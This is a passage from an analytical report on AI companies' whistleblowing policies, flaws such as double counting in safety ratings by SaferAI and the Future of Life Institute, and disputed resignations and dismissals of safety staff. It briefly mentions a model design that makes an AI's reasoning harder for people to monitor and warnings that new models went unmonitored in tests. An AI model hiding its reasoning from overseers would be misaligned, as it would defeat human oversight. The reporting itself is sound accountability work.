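Outsiders could check many of these answers if companies published their whistleblowing policies. AIWI, the nonprofit that is also surveying AI company staff, launched a campaign for publication on 30 July 2025 at an event on Capitol Hill. OpenAI was then the only frontier company that had published its policy, according to AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025). More than 30 organisations and experts backed the campaign, including Transparency International and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig.

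In its launch notice, *AI Companies*, AIWI asks companies to publish complete documents that explain who is protected, what they can report, how the company investigates and when staff may go outside it. The campaign also wants evidence that the policies work, according to WIN (2025), a whistleblowing network that supports it. AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing these policies, because the policies contain no trade secrets, and notes that firms such as the chip-equipment maker ASML already publish theirs.

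This argument is strong because a whistleblowing policy contains nothing that would help a competitor build a better model, and the company has to show it to thousands of employees anyway. The one downside of publishing it is that a weak policy would embarrass the company, but outsiders have reason to want weak policies exposed.

By June 2026 the number of companies with a public policy had risen from one to two. It is unclear how much the campaign influenced Anthropic's decision. In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it expected to share more soon, and it had already endorsed a Californian bill that protects whistleblowers at AI companies. None of the nine companies got any marks for measuring how well its system works, so the campaign's further request has had no visible effect so far.

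Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that an AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

### Why xAI got 75% from SaferAI and an F from the panel

SaferAI's scores for speak-up culture look very different from the institute's:

| Company | SaferAI, speak-up culture | Institute, policy score (July 2026) | Panel, governance grade (July 2026) |
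|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 5.7 | B |
| xAI | 75% | 1.0 | F |
| OpenAI | 25% | 5.4 | C |

Both organisations had seen the promise in xAI's framework about staff who warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety. SaferAI scored only the framework, but the institute could compare the promise with xAI's answers to the 2025 questionnaire. xAI said that its whistleblowing policy covered breaches of the law, but it did not tick the boxes for breaches of its own safety framework or pressure to suppress safety concerns. It also said that the policy did not explicitly prohibit any of the seven listed forms of retaliation and set no deadlines for investigations.

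Suppose the engineer whose model scored 65% on the hacking test worked at xAI, and her research lead told her to leave the result out. Leaving it out might violate the safety framework without breaking any law, so the whistleblowing policy might not cover her report. The promise in the framework would help only if she went to a government agency and the hacking score counted as an imminent threat to public safety, and most engineers would not want to risk their jobs on those conditions being met.

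SaferAI found no promise against retaliation in OpenAI's framework, but OpenAI makes that promise in its whistleblowing policy, which SaferAI did not score. The engineer would be better protected at OpenAI than at xAI, at least on paper, although SaferAI's scores suggest the reverse.

xAI's F reflects its legal structure as well as whistleblowing, and the company gave up its status as a benefit corporation in 2024. According to the reviewers' published comments, grades for the weaker companies depended largely on a lack of evidence, and reviewers disagreed about how to treat it. Some saw little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation.

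The two ratings agree more closely on who can stop a launch. In its comments on safety frameworks, the panel criticises OpenAI for letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group and xAI for having no defined decision-maker or oversight body. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also recommends that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and arrange independent audits. This agreement doesn't independently confirm SaferAI's findings, though, because SaferAI supplied the institute with its indicators and evidence for that domain.

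### How far to trust the answers

The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official statements are true. Even without inside access, outsiders can find reasons for caution in some of the companies' questionnaire answers.

One question was whether staff are protected if they go to regulators, journalists or campaign groups after internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the strongest option, "full" protection, but explained in a note beside the answer that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce laws. An employee who relied on the "full" answer and called a journalist could be in serious trouble. The institute's staff seem to have noticed this, since they lowered OpenAI's score for protecting public disclosure from 10 out of 10 in December to 5.

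Google DeepMind answered in 2025 that it had a public whistleblowing policy, then explained in a comment that its code of conduct was public and that several internal policies covered the subject. The institute concluded that the company had no public policy. I would not assume bad faith in either case, because multiple-choice questions are a poor fit for complicated policies. But in both cases the comment was more accurate than the multiple-choice answer, and many answers came without a comment.

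The scoring is also less stable than one decimal place suggests. Google DeepMind reported no changes in 2026, and the institute again relied on the company's earlier answers, but the company's policy score rose from 4.9 to 5.6. Institute staff had raised its mark for confidentiality from 2 to 8 and cut its mark for anonymous two-way reporting from 10 to 0. That 0.7 rise is larger than the gap between the three leading companies. The new score also seems to contain an arithmetic error. Google DeepMind has a 10 on all four AI-specific items, but their printed average is 9, as it was in December. With the correct average, the company's total would be 5.8 and it would rank first.

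The staff gave an item zero when they found no information on it, so a low score can mean a bad policy or an undisclosed one. Meta did not answer the questionnaire in December but did in 2026, and its score rose by 2.5 points. Much of that rise may reflect what it disclosed rather than any new protection for its employees.

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not reply to the questionnaire in 2026. Silence is weak evidence that a company's policy is poor. A company with an excellent policy has a good reason to describe it, but it may also have little interest in helping an American campaign group grade it.

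### A rating by campaigners

The Future of Life Institute wants to change how companies behave by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards", according to a two-page summary of its *AI Safety Index* (2026). AIWI, which campaigns for companies to publish their policies, supported the institute's research on the quality of those policies. Russell backed AIWI's campaign and sits on the panel that grades companies partly on whether they have published them.

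The grades may still be right. People who care about whistleblowing are likely to know what a good policy contains, and the institute publishes its evidence so that others can disagree with it. Campaigners might grade every company harshly, but that would lower all the grades without changing their order, so the ranking deserves more trust than the letter grades.

Bias is more likely where companies score higher for agreeing with the index's makers. One indicator, in the domain on information sharing, is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. Even the sheet on reporting culture lists Anthropic's support for the Californian bill as evidence. Supporting a law that protects whistleblowers is a good sign, but it is little evidence of whether an engineer at Anthropic can tell her manager that a test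 was too easy.

### What the panel could see of safety culture

The Future of Life Institute admits that its focus on practices it can document "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". The indicator on reporting culture comes closest to measuring safety culture, but its evidence is mostly news stories and lawsuits. Several of the cases listed for Google concern misconduct by managers in its sales and cloud businesses, which have little to do with testing AI models. A judge dismissed the claims in one of these cases.

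A record built from public cases also favours companies where nobody dares to complain. The institute found no reported retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Their staff may be content or frightened, or journalists may be less interested in them than in the staff of Google, which also employs far more people. A reader can't tell which from a count of zero, and the same is true of calls to a hotline.

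The institute's description of good practice includes a better measure, an anonymous staff survey in which at least 70% agree they can raise safety concerns without fear. The grading sheets list no such survey for any of the nine companies.

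## Double counting when governance is scored beside the practices it shapes

The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's study of safety frameworks both add marks for governance to marks for the practices that good governance should improve. SaferAI's first ratings, released on 2 October 2024, did not do this. They ran from 0 to 5 and covered how companies identify risks, decide which are acceptable and reduce them. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said the ratings were meant to develop a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk (Chow 2024).

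SaferAI left governance out of its scoring because it saw governance as largely an upstream factor, so including it might cause double counting. It still considered governance important and planned to address it in the next version.

SaferAI's later study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gives governance a quarter of the total score, alongside identifying, analysing and treating risks. The total is a weighted average of the four, so it doesn't correct for overlap between governance and the other three.

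### What one point of governance is worth

Call the governance score G and the average of the three practice scores P. Then:

total = 0.25 × G + 0.75 × P

Suppose that each practice score rises by 0.6 points when governance rises by one point, because a company with a stronger risk officer and less frightened staff runs harder tests. (The 0.6 is invented.) One extra point of governance then moves the total by:

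0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70

A company that raises its governance score from 20 to 30 therefore gains seven points overall, although the stated weight of 25% suggests it would gain 2.5.

The company's tests improved, and it deserves the 0.45 points that come from them. Only the other 0.25 points of the difference are in dispute. If SaferAI dropped governance and gave each practice a third of the total, the same improvement would still be worth 0.60 points.

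The increase from 0.60 to 0.70 understates the effect, because including governance also reduces the credit for improvements that have nothing to do with it. Suppose another company hires better testers and raises all three practice scores by one point while its governance stays the same. Its total rises by a full point if governance is left out, but by only 0.75 if governance is included. Including governance therefore raises the value of a governance point from 60% to 93% of the value of a point on every practice.

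### The scores of twelve companies

SaferAI's published results allow a rough test of how closely governance and the practices move together:

| Company | Governance | Average of the other three | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 29.3% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 32.7% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 19.7% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 23.3% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 23.3% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 16.0% | 18% |
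| Amazon | 21% | 16.7% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 16.0% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 13.0% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 11.3% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 7.3% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8.0% | 8% |

The correlation between the governance column and the average of the other three is 0.64. The overall score is unsuitable for this comparison because it includes governance. Using it would give a correlation of 0.84, partly because governance would be correlated with itself. Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2008) discuss this mistake in a handbook on composite scores, written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the JRC, the European Commission's research centre. They note that many indices of sustainable development include national income, and advise removing it before comparing such an index with national income.

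On average, companies that scored one point higher on governance scored 0.41 points higher on the other three groups. If governance caused all of that difference, raising the governance score by one point would raise the total by about 0.56 points, more than twice governance's stated weight.

If governance is left out of the score, OpenAI overtakes Anthropic and leads by more than three points. G42, whose framework SaferAI helped write, falls from third to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. Anthropic leads only if governance counts for more than about 19% of the total, and G42 comes third only if it counts for more than about 14%. SaferAI's 25% weight is reasonable, but so is 15%, which would put OpenAI first.

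Removing the governance scores changes the ranking because they contain something the practice scores don't, which could be real information or noise. If they only repeated the practice scores, the order would stay much the same, so these changes in rank are not themselves a sign of double counting.

### Why the correlation doesn't show that governance is the cause

The correlation is based on only twelve companies, and they are the ones that chose to publish a framework, not a random sample. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.11 to 0.89, or from almost no link to a very strong one. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, the correlation is only 0.27.

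Practices could also shape governance, as could have happened with banks' risk officers. A company that writes a detailed rule for holding back a dangerous model has to name someone to apply it, so a better practice can improve its governance on paper.

Or something else could raise both scores. A company with a large policy team will probably write more about both its committees and its hacking tests, even if neither affects the other.

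The correlations are also hard to explain if governance drives all the other practices. Governance has a correlation of 0.75 with treating risks, but only 0.47 with identifying them and 0.37 with analysing them. The strongest correlation, 0.91, is between identifying and analysing risks. Part of that may come from how the scoring was done, because the same researcher did the initial scoring for all three practice groups. A rater who is slightly generous to a company in one group may be generous to it in the others.

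### The same evidence in two places

In 2024, SaferAI worried that scoring governance beside the practices it shapes could lead to double counting. A fact can also get extra weight when raters use the same document twice, whether or not governance affects those practices.

The Future of Life Institute's index is an example of double counting because it covers whistleblowing in two separate domains. Three of its four indicators for governance and accountability concern whistleblowing, as does most of the culture row in the grading sheet for safety frameworks. The grading sheets for both domains include xAI's promise about staff who warn government agencies of imminent threats and Meta's plan for anonymous reports about breaches of its framework.

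Each domain is a sixth of the overall grade. If a better whistleblowing policy leads reviewers to raise a company from C to C+ in one domain, a gain of 0.3 points, its overall score rises by 0.05. If the same policy raises the company from C to C+ in both domains, its overall score rises by 0.10. Nobody outside the panel can work out how often one policy raises both grades.

Some companies that have no safety framework also get credit twice for signing a pledge. Mistral's signature on the Seoul commitments is an indicator under information sharing, and the grading sheet for safety frameworks cites the same commitments in place of the framework Mistral never published. Mistral still got an F for safety frameworks, so the extra credit can't have raised its grade there much.

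SaferAI's scores overlap in the same way. Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its standard ones. SaferAI cites this promise twice, under treating risks for how the company reports test results and under governance for how it shares information. When xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, SaferAI lowered xAI's scores for both treating risks and governance. Overlaps like these may account for some of the 0.75 correlation between the two groups, though they involve only a few of the 65 criteria.

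Raters can fix double counting fairly easily by keeping a list of the promises they have already credited and deciding where each one belongs. When a company can meet the same goal in more than one way, raters can take the highest score instead of adding the scores together, as SaferAI already does for some criteria.

### Companies that publish more

A company's openness can raise all its scores. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor practice. Answering the institute's questionnaire is an indicator under information sharing, so a company that answers gets credit for answering, and often again for what it discloses.

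Suppose two companies have identical practices, which would earn 50% in every group if raters could see everything. One publishes 80% of the relevant evidence and the other publishes 40%. If missing evidence counts as zero, as it does in the institute's whistleblowing scores, the first company scores 40% in every group and the second scores 20%. Across many companies that differed in this way, governance scores would correlate strongly with all the other scores even if governance had no effect on practices. Dropping governance wouldn't help, because the two companies would still be 20 points apart.

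Openness deserves some credit, since outsiders can hold a company to what it publishes. But raters should give that credit only once, in a separate category. In other categories, they could treat missing evidence as unknown and publish a range. The unseen 20% of the first company's evidence could be worth anything from zero to full marks, so the company's range would be 40% to 60%. The second company's would be 20% to 80%. Both ranges contain the true 50%, and the wider one shows readers that the second company is harder to judge but not necessarily worse.

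### When governance is redundant

The best case for leaving governance out is that outsiders care about results. The OECD and JRC handbook criticises indices that mix inputs with outputs. For instance, an innovation index might combine research spending with the number of new products. If the index is supposed to measure how well a country innovates, it should count only the products, because a country shouldn't get credit for spending that produces nothing.

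A risk officer is an input in this sense. An outsider who could rerun the hacking test on which the engineer's model scored 65%, and check that the company's filter was too weak, would know that the model wasn't ready. Learning that the risk officer reports to the board wouldn't change that judgement. If practices are well measured and only the present matters, governance is redundant, and scoring it just rewards companies for having the right job titles.

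But outsiders rarely measure practices well. SaferAI, for example, read companies' promises about tests, and a company with weak tests can still make them sound good. Knowing how the company is governed can help an outsider guess what the description leaves out.

Suppose that half of all companies test rigorously, and that 70% of rigorous companies and 50% of lax ones publish convincing descriptions of their tests. An outsider who reads a convincing description should put the chance that the company is rigorous at 58%. Suppose also that 60% of rigorous companies and 30% of lax ones have independent internal auditors, regardless of how convincing their descriptions are. If the outsider learns that this company has such auditors, the chance rises to 74%. The auditors are useful evidence because rigorous companies are more likely to have them, even if they didn't improve the tests.

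The example overstates the value of governance scores, because it assumes that the outsider knows the auditors exist. SaferAI took its evidence on governance from the same documents as its evidence on practices, so a company that exaggerates one may well exaggerate the other. Evidence from other sources, such as a company's legal structure, is worth more because it doesn't depend on how well someone wrote the safety framework.

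### Predicting whether a promise will hold

Governance could also matter because outsiders want to know what a company will do next year. A company with excellent tests today may cancel them when a competitor gets ahead. In principle, a board that can overrule the chief executive makes that less likely.

The record so far gives little support for using governance scores in this way. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, which the reviewers described as "moving the goalposts". These four companies' governance scores in SaferAI's study range from 12% to 49%. The fifth leading developer, xAI, weakened its promise on outside testing, so there is no leading company with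 intact promises to compare them with. Investors who relied on commercial governance ratings before the financial crisis also had little success identifying the safer banks.

Specific rules on who decides are more useful than the scores. Anthropic's April 2026 policy allows the company to justify going ahead partly by comparing its risks and protections with its competitors'. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve it. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

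This rule is hard to call redundant. A promise to be careful unless competitors are careless means little until readers know who decides that competitors have been careless. If the people who want to launch can decide that alone, the promise probably won't restrain them. Several companies' frameworks now allow for what competitors do, and an outsider can't properly judge the practice under these promises without knowing about the governance.

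### Leaving governance out, or showing it separately

The simplest remedy is to leave governance out of the score, as SaferAI did in 2024. Governance then counts only through its effect on the practices. However, a company could abolish its board's risk committee and keep the same score until its practices got worse, which might take years. Leaving governance out also fits badly with SaferAI's aim of setting a standard, because a standard that doesn't cover governance gives companies no reason to improve it.

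A better option is to publish the governance score beside the practice scores without adding them together. The OECD and JRC handbook recommends breaking down composite scores like this, and illustrates it with an index of countries' technological achievement. Finland and Japan have similar overall scores, 74 and 70, but Japan scores 100 on patents to Finland's 19, and Finland scores 86 on internet use to Japan's 21. Someone who wants to know where inventions come from would learn much more from the separate scores.

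Separate scores for governance and practices also show differences between AI companies that their overall scores hide. G42 scores 24% overall, but it has 38% for governance and about 20% for practices, so its promises about oversight are much stronger than its promises about the practices to be overseen. Google DeepMind scores 20% overall, with 12% for governance and 23% for practices, which suggests the opposite problem, or at least that it writes less about its committees. Reporting the two scores separately also means that raters don't have to choose a weight that nobody can justify.

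The profile also has weaknesses. Readers still count a promise twice when it appears in both columns, and openness still raises both. Many readers will also average the columns into one score.

### Discounting promises

If the aim is to predict what companies will do, assessors could use governance to discount the score for promised practices instead of awarding separate points for it. Suppose company A's promised practices would earn 80 points and outsiders think it has a 50% chance of keeping its promises, while company B's would earn 60 points and it has a 90% chance. If a broken promise earns nothing, A's expected score is 40 and B's is 54. A weighted average that treated those chances as governance scores and gave them a quarter of the weight would put A ahead, by 72.5 to 67.5.

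The discount makes more sense here, because a good risk officer has no value to the public without something worth enforcing, and even a good promise has little value if nobody enforces it. The discount should apply only to promises. Outsiders who have already confirmed that a filter works have no reason to mark it down for weak governance.

But nobody knows the chances, and using SaferAI's governance scores in their place would give absurd results. Google DeepMind's 23% for practices would shrink to less than 3%, perhaps only because its framework is vaguely worded. Multiplying the scores makes an error in the governance score much more damaging than adding them does.

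A milder version is the geometric mean, which multiplies two scores and takes the square root. A company with 80 for practices and 10 for governance has an ordinary average of 45, the same as a company with 45 for both. The first company's geometric mean is only 28, while the second's is still 45. According to the OECD and JRC handbook, this method makes it harder to offset a weakness with a strength elsewhere and gives companies more reason to improve their weakest area. It doesn't require an estimate of whether companies keep their promises, but a bad governance score still lowers the combined score a lot.

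### Changing the weights

Another response to double counting is to give less weight to indicators that correlate. The OECD and JRC handbook describes this as common practice but warns against doing it mechanically. In an index of how ready countries are for online business, the share of firms that use the internet correlated at 0.88 with the share that have a website, but these may still be different things, and both may be worth measuring.

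Applying the mechanical rule to SaferAI's results would cut the weights for identifying and analysing risks, whose correlation is 0.91, before the weight for governance. That would be a mistake, because identifying and analysing risks are clearly different jobs. A company can recognise that its model might help hackers without ever deciding how much help is too much.

It would be a mistake to instead lower the weight of governance until its total influence, including its effect through the practices, equals the intended 25%, because that treats real improvements in testing as something to cancel out. In the invented example, it also can't work. Even with a weight of zero, governance moves the total by 0.60 points through the practices. Bringing that down to 0.25 would require a weight of −87.5%, and companies would lose points for having a better risk officer.

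Varying the weights is still worthwhile because it shows how much they matter. Nardo and colleagues recommend publishing the range of ranks that different reasonable choices produce. For SaferAI's study, this would mean stating that Anthropic and OpenAI swap places at a governance weight of about 19%.

### Estimating a hidden quality

The most sophisticated remedy is a latent-variable model, which treats each score as an imperfect sign of something nobody can observe directly, such as how well a company manages risk overall:

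score = baseline + strength of link × hidden quality + error

The model estimates the hidden quality from how the scores rise and fall together, so two scores that carry the same information don't automatically count as two achievements. Psychologists use such models to estimate abilities from test answers.

This works best when the hidden quality produces all the scores, as mathematical ability produces right answers on a maths test. Governance fits this pattern less well, because it is supposed to be a cause of good risk management, not just a sign of it. A model could treat it as a cause, but someone would have to specify in advance the direction of influence, which the twelve scores can't establish. The 2008 handbook left the distinction between indicators that are causes and those that are effects to future editions.

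Twelve companies are also far too few to estimate how SaferAI's 65 criteria, which form 2,080 pairs, relate to one another. The OECD and JRC handbook advises against this kind of analysis when the sample is small compared with the number of indicators. Using only the four group scores would make the calculation possible, but one unusual company could change the result.

Even with more companies, the model might find the wrong hidden quality. If openness raises every score, it is what the scores have most in common, and it could be mistaken for good risk management. Related methods such as principal component analysis also give little weight to indicators that don't move with the rest, and speak-up culture could easily be one of these. A company with poor documents and engineers who aren't afraid to speak up would look like an anomaly, although their willingness to speak up may be the most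 important thing to know about it.

For now, the separate profile is the best of these remedies, provided that raters credit each promise only once and show missing evidence as a range. Outsiders already have the data it needs, and it tells readers both about today's tests and about who could cancel them. The discount would be better for predicting behaviour if someone built a record of which companies had kept their promises under pressure. SaferAI has started by comparing successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, but this shows only changes in wording, so it can't reveal when a company breaks a promise without rewriting it.

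## What resignations, dismissals and open letters reveal

If a company breaks a promise without rewriting its framework, outsiders will probably hear of it from someone who worked there, if at all. Since 2024, staff at frontier AI developers have resigned in protest, signed open letters and publicly disputed their dismissals. Their accounts are like medical case reports, which describe single patients. A case report can show that a drug sometimes damages the liver, but not how often, because doctors don't usually write up patients who felt fine. Likewise, one employee's account can show that a company punished a critic, but not how common this is there or whether its competitors are worse.

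An account can also be better evidence on some points than on others. A former employee may have kept a copy of a written rule and remember exactly what a manager said, but usually has to guess what the colleagues who stayed now think.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

When researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. If he refused, he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity, a stake in the company he had already earned. He refused anyway, and OpenAI backed down after journalists covered the story. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, recount this in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, but OpenAI's retreat supports the main point of their account.

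The case is unusually good evidence about written policy because the contract itself was the problem, so outsiders don't have to work out what any manager privately intended. The effect on staff is harder to establish. A clause like this works best when people sign, keep their equity and say nothing, so that the company never has to enforce it. Outsiders heard about it because one person was willing to lose a large amount of money, and they still don't know how many of the people who signed had something worth saying.

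Others soon raised concerns about OpenAI, as Kokotajlo had. In July 2024, five senators asked the company about agreements that might have stopped employees from reporting risks to regulators, according to the Whistleblowers Blog. Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had also filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. He was well placed to notice this but less able to explain why other safety researchers had resigned, and he offered his view of their reasons only as a suspicion.

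### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They wanted companies to let researchers raise concerns internally and in public without fear of retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). They also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while most of the dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal.

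Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the letter for giving few details. That is fair, although the signatories said broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". An outsider can't tell from the letter whether they were holding back alarming facts or had only general worries, so it is almost useless as evidence about particular incidents. It is decent evidence about contracts, since thirteen people put their complaint on record and a company could have answered it by publishing its contracts.

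Eleven of the letter's thirteen signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The letter appeared a few weeks after the story about the exit agreements, when people at OpenAI had a shared grievance and journalists were keen to hear it, so the count doesn't show that OpenAI treated its staff worse.

### Meta and a former employee's book

OpenAI backed down over Kokotajlo's equity, but Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. Meta went to arbitration, a private alternative to court, and the arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. The arbitrator based the order on the contract she had signed when she left, and did not rule on whether the book was accurate.

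Outsiders learn more about a company's practice when it enforces a clause than from the clause's existence. Anyone at Meta who has signed a similar contract now knows that the company is willing to use it, whatever Meta has written in its code of conduct about raising concerns. The order did not stop the publisher from selling the book, and the dispute probably helped sales, but an engineer with a warning about a hacking test won't usually have a publisher. The book is mostly about how executives ran a social network, so it contains little about the people who test Meta's AI models.

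### A resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, giving up his equity, and wrote on X that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within days, dozens of members of Congress were calling for action, according to Solender (2026) in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Coxon also accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead irresponsibly, according to a Reuters story that BNN Bloomberg published as *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026).

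The reaction of Coxon's colleagues is more informative about Anthropic than his resignation. Evan Hubinger, a scientist who still works there, wrote publicly that Coxon was "correct", and another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction could happen in the next few years. They would probably have kept quiet if they had expected to be fired for embarrassing their employer, so this is some of the better public evidence of a speak-up culture at a frontier developer.

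Coxon's resignation is limited evidence because Anthropic's leaders have themselves warned of catastrophe for years, and agreeing with them in stronger language is much safer than writing that a named manager buried a test result. The resignation also reveals almost nothing about Anthropic's written policies, though it is consistent with the company's claim that none of its agreements could deter people from disclosing safety concerns.

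Coxon's giving up equity is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it doesn't make his prediction correct. Working at one company for four months doesn't give anyone special knowledge of whether AI will kill everyone by 2030. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. An outsider can reasonably doubt the forecast and still believe what Coxon reports about his colleagues' views, particularly since some of them confirmed it.

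### Dismissals with two explanations

Employees who resign can give their own reasons for leaving, but after a dismissal the employer and the employee often give different explanations. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a safety team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on one, for alleged leaks. The Information reported that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

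Aschenbrenner also gave a different reason for his dismissal, which the blogger thezvi summarises in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo criticising OpenAI's cybersecurity, and he shared it with the board after a major security incident. The company reprimanded him for sharing it and later dismissed him. By his account, OpenAI told him he would have kept his job if he had not sent the memo.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, who had opposed a planned feature for erotic content. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues include her case in what they call a pattern, but concede that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation.

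Both explanations for a dismissal can be true, because an employee may break a rule and the company may enforce it only because that employee is a nuisance. To judge a dismissal, outsiders need to know how the company would have treated a colleague who did the same thing but had never criticised anyone. Aschenbrenner's account would show this if outsiders could confirm it, but they have only his word. In Beiermeister's case, they would need to know how OpenAI handled similar complaints about other executives, and companies almost never publish that.

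### The three safety researchers at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

OpenAI said the safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. On 9 October it wrote that an investigation had found breaches of "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company did not say what the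 information was or who had received it.

The researchers have been more specific, in social media posts and in a letter of 8 October:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people knew about this work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
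| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked the IT staff to remove it. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI has not published its account of these conversations. Korbak says he was given the reason verbally, so there may be no document to check.

The reason Balesni reports seems to contradict OpenAI's statement that the dismissals were not about speaking out, but both can be true if the company objected to what he shared rather than to his speaking out. Outsiders can't tell whether that was the case without details from OpenAI.

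Korbak and colleagues deny leaking the story behind a 1 September news article about a design that makes the reasoning of Astra, a new OpenAI model, harder for people to monitor. They say the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs. That is a plausible reason to believe them, though people sometimes leak against their own interests.

Neither side disputes that OpenAI wanted METR to investigate, that Korbak was supposed to talk to METR, or that all three lost their jobs within weeks of the investigation's results. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say the company was still writing its policies for the investigation as the work went on. Both could be right if a general ban on sharing confidential information was clear but nobody had worked out how it applied to an investigation in which outsiders were supposed to see such information.

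### What has emerged since

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report of 22 October that OpenAI's security staff had asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set messages to delete automatically after a set time in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

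According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI suspected the researchers of passing details of its model designs to Greenblatt, and began investigating after the article about Astra. Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, was one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak at least had an obvious professional reason to talk to him, though it is less clear why he used messages that delete themselves.

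The researchers' use of disappearing Signal messages makes OpenAI's account more believable, because a company can hardly check what its staff share if the messages vanish. OpenAI also had recent cause for alarm, since police had arrested one of its engineers a few weeks earlier for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. But many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, so the deleted messages don't establish whether anyone leaked a design. It would help to know how many other OpenAI employees use Signal this way, and whether any have lost their jobs for it.

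Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI has dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The lawmakers call the three "apparent whistleblowers" and set a deadline of 13 November for a reply.

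Their letter also contains a claim that may matter more for judging OpenAI's culture. Citing the *New York Times*, the lawmakers write that months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this account is right, the employees were willing to speak up but their warning changed nothing, a problem that an anonymous hotline would not have solved.

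Campaigners have drawn broader conclusions. Koch and two co-authors write in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI polices its safety staff but not its own behaviour. They point out that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed an accord that commits companies to work with an independent evaluator. The timing looks bad, but their commentary relies on the researchers' account of why OpenAI dismissed them, which is disputed.

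### What the dismissals show about OpenAI

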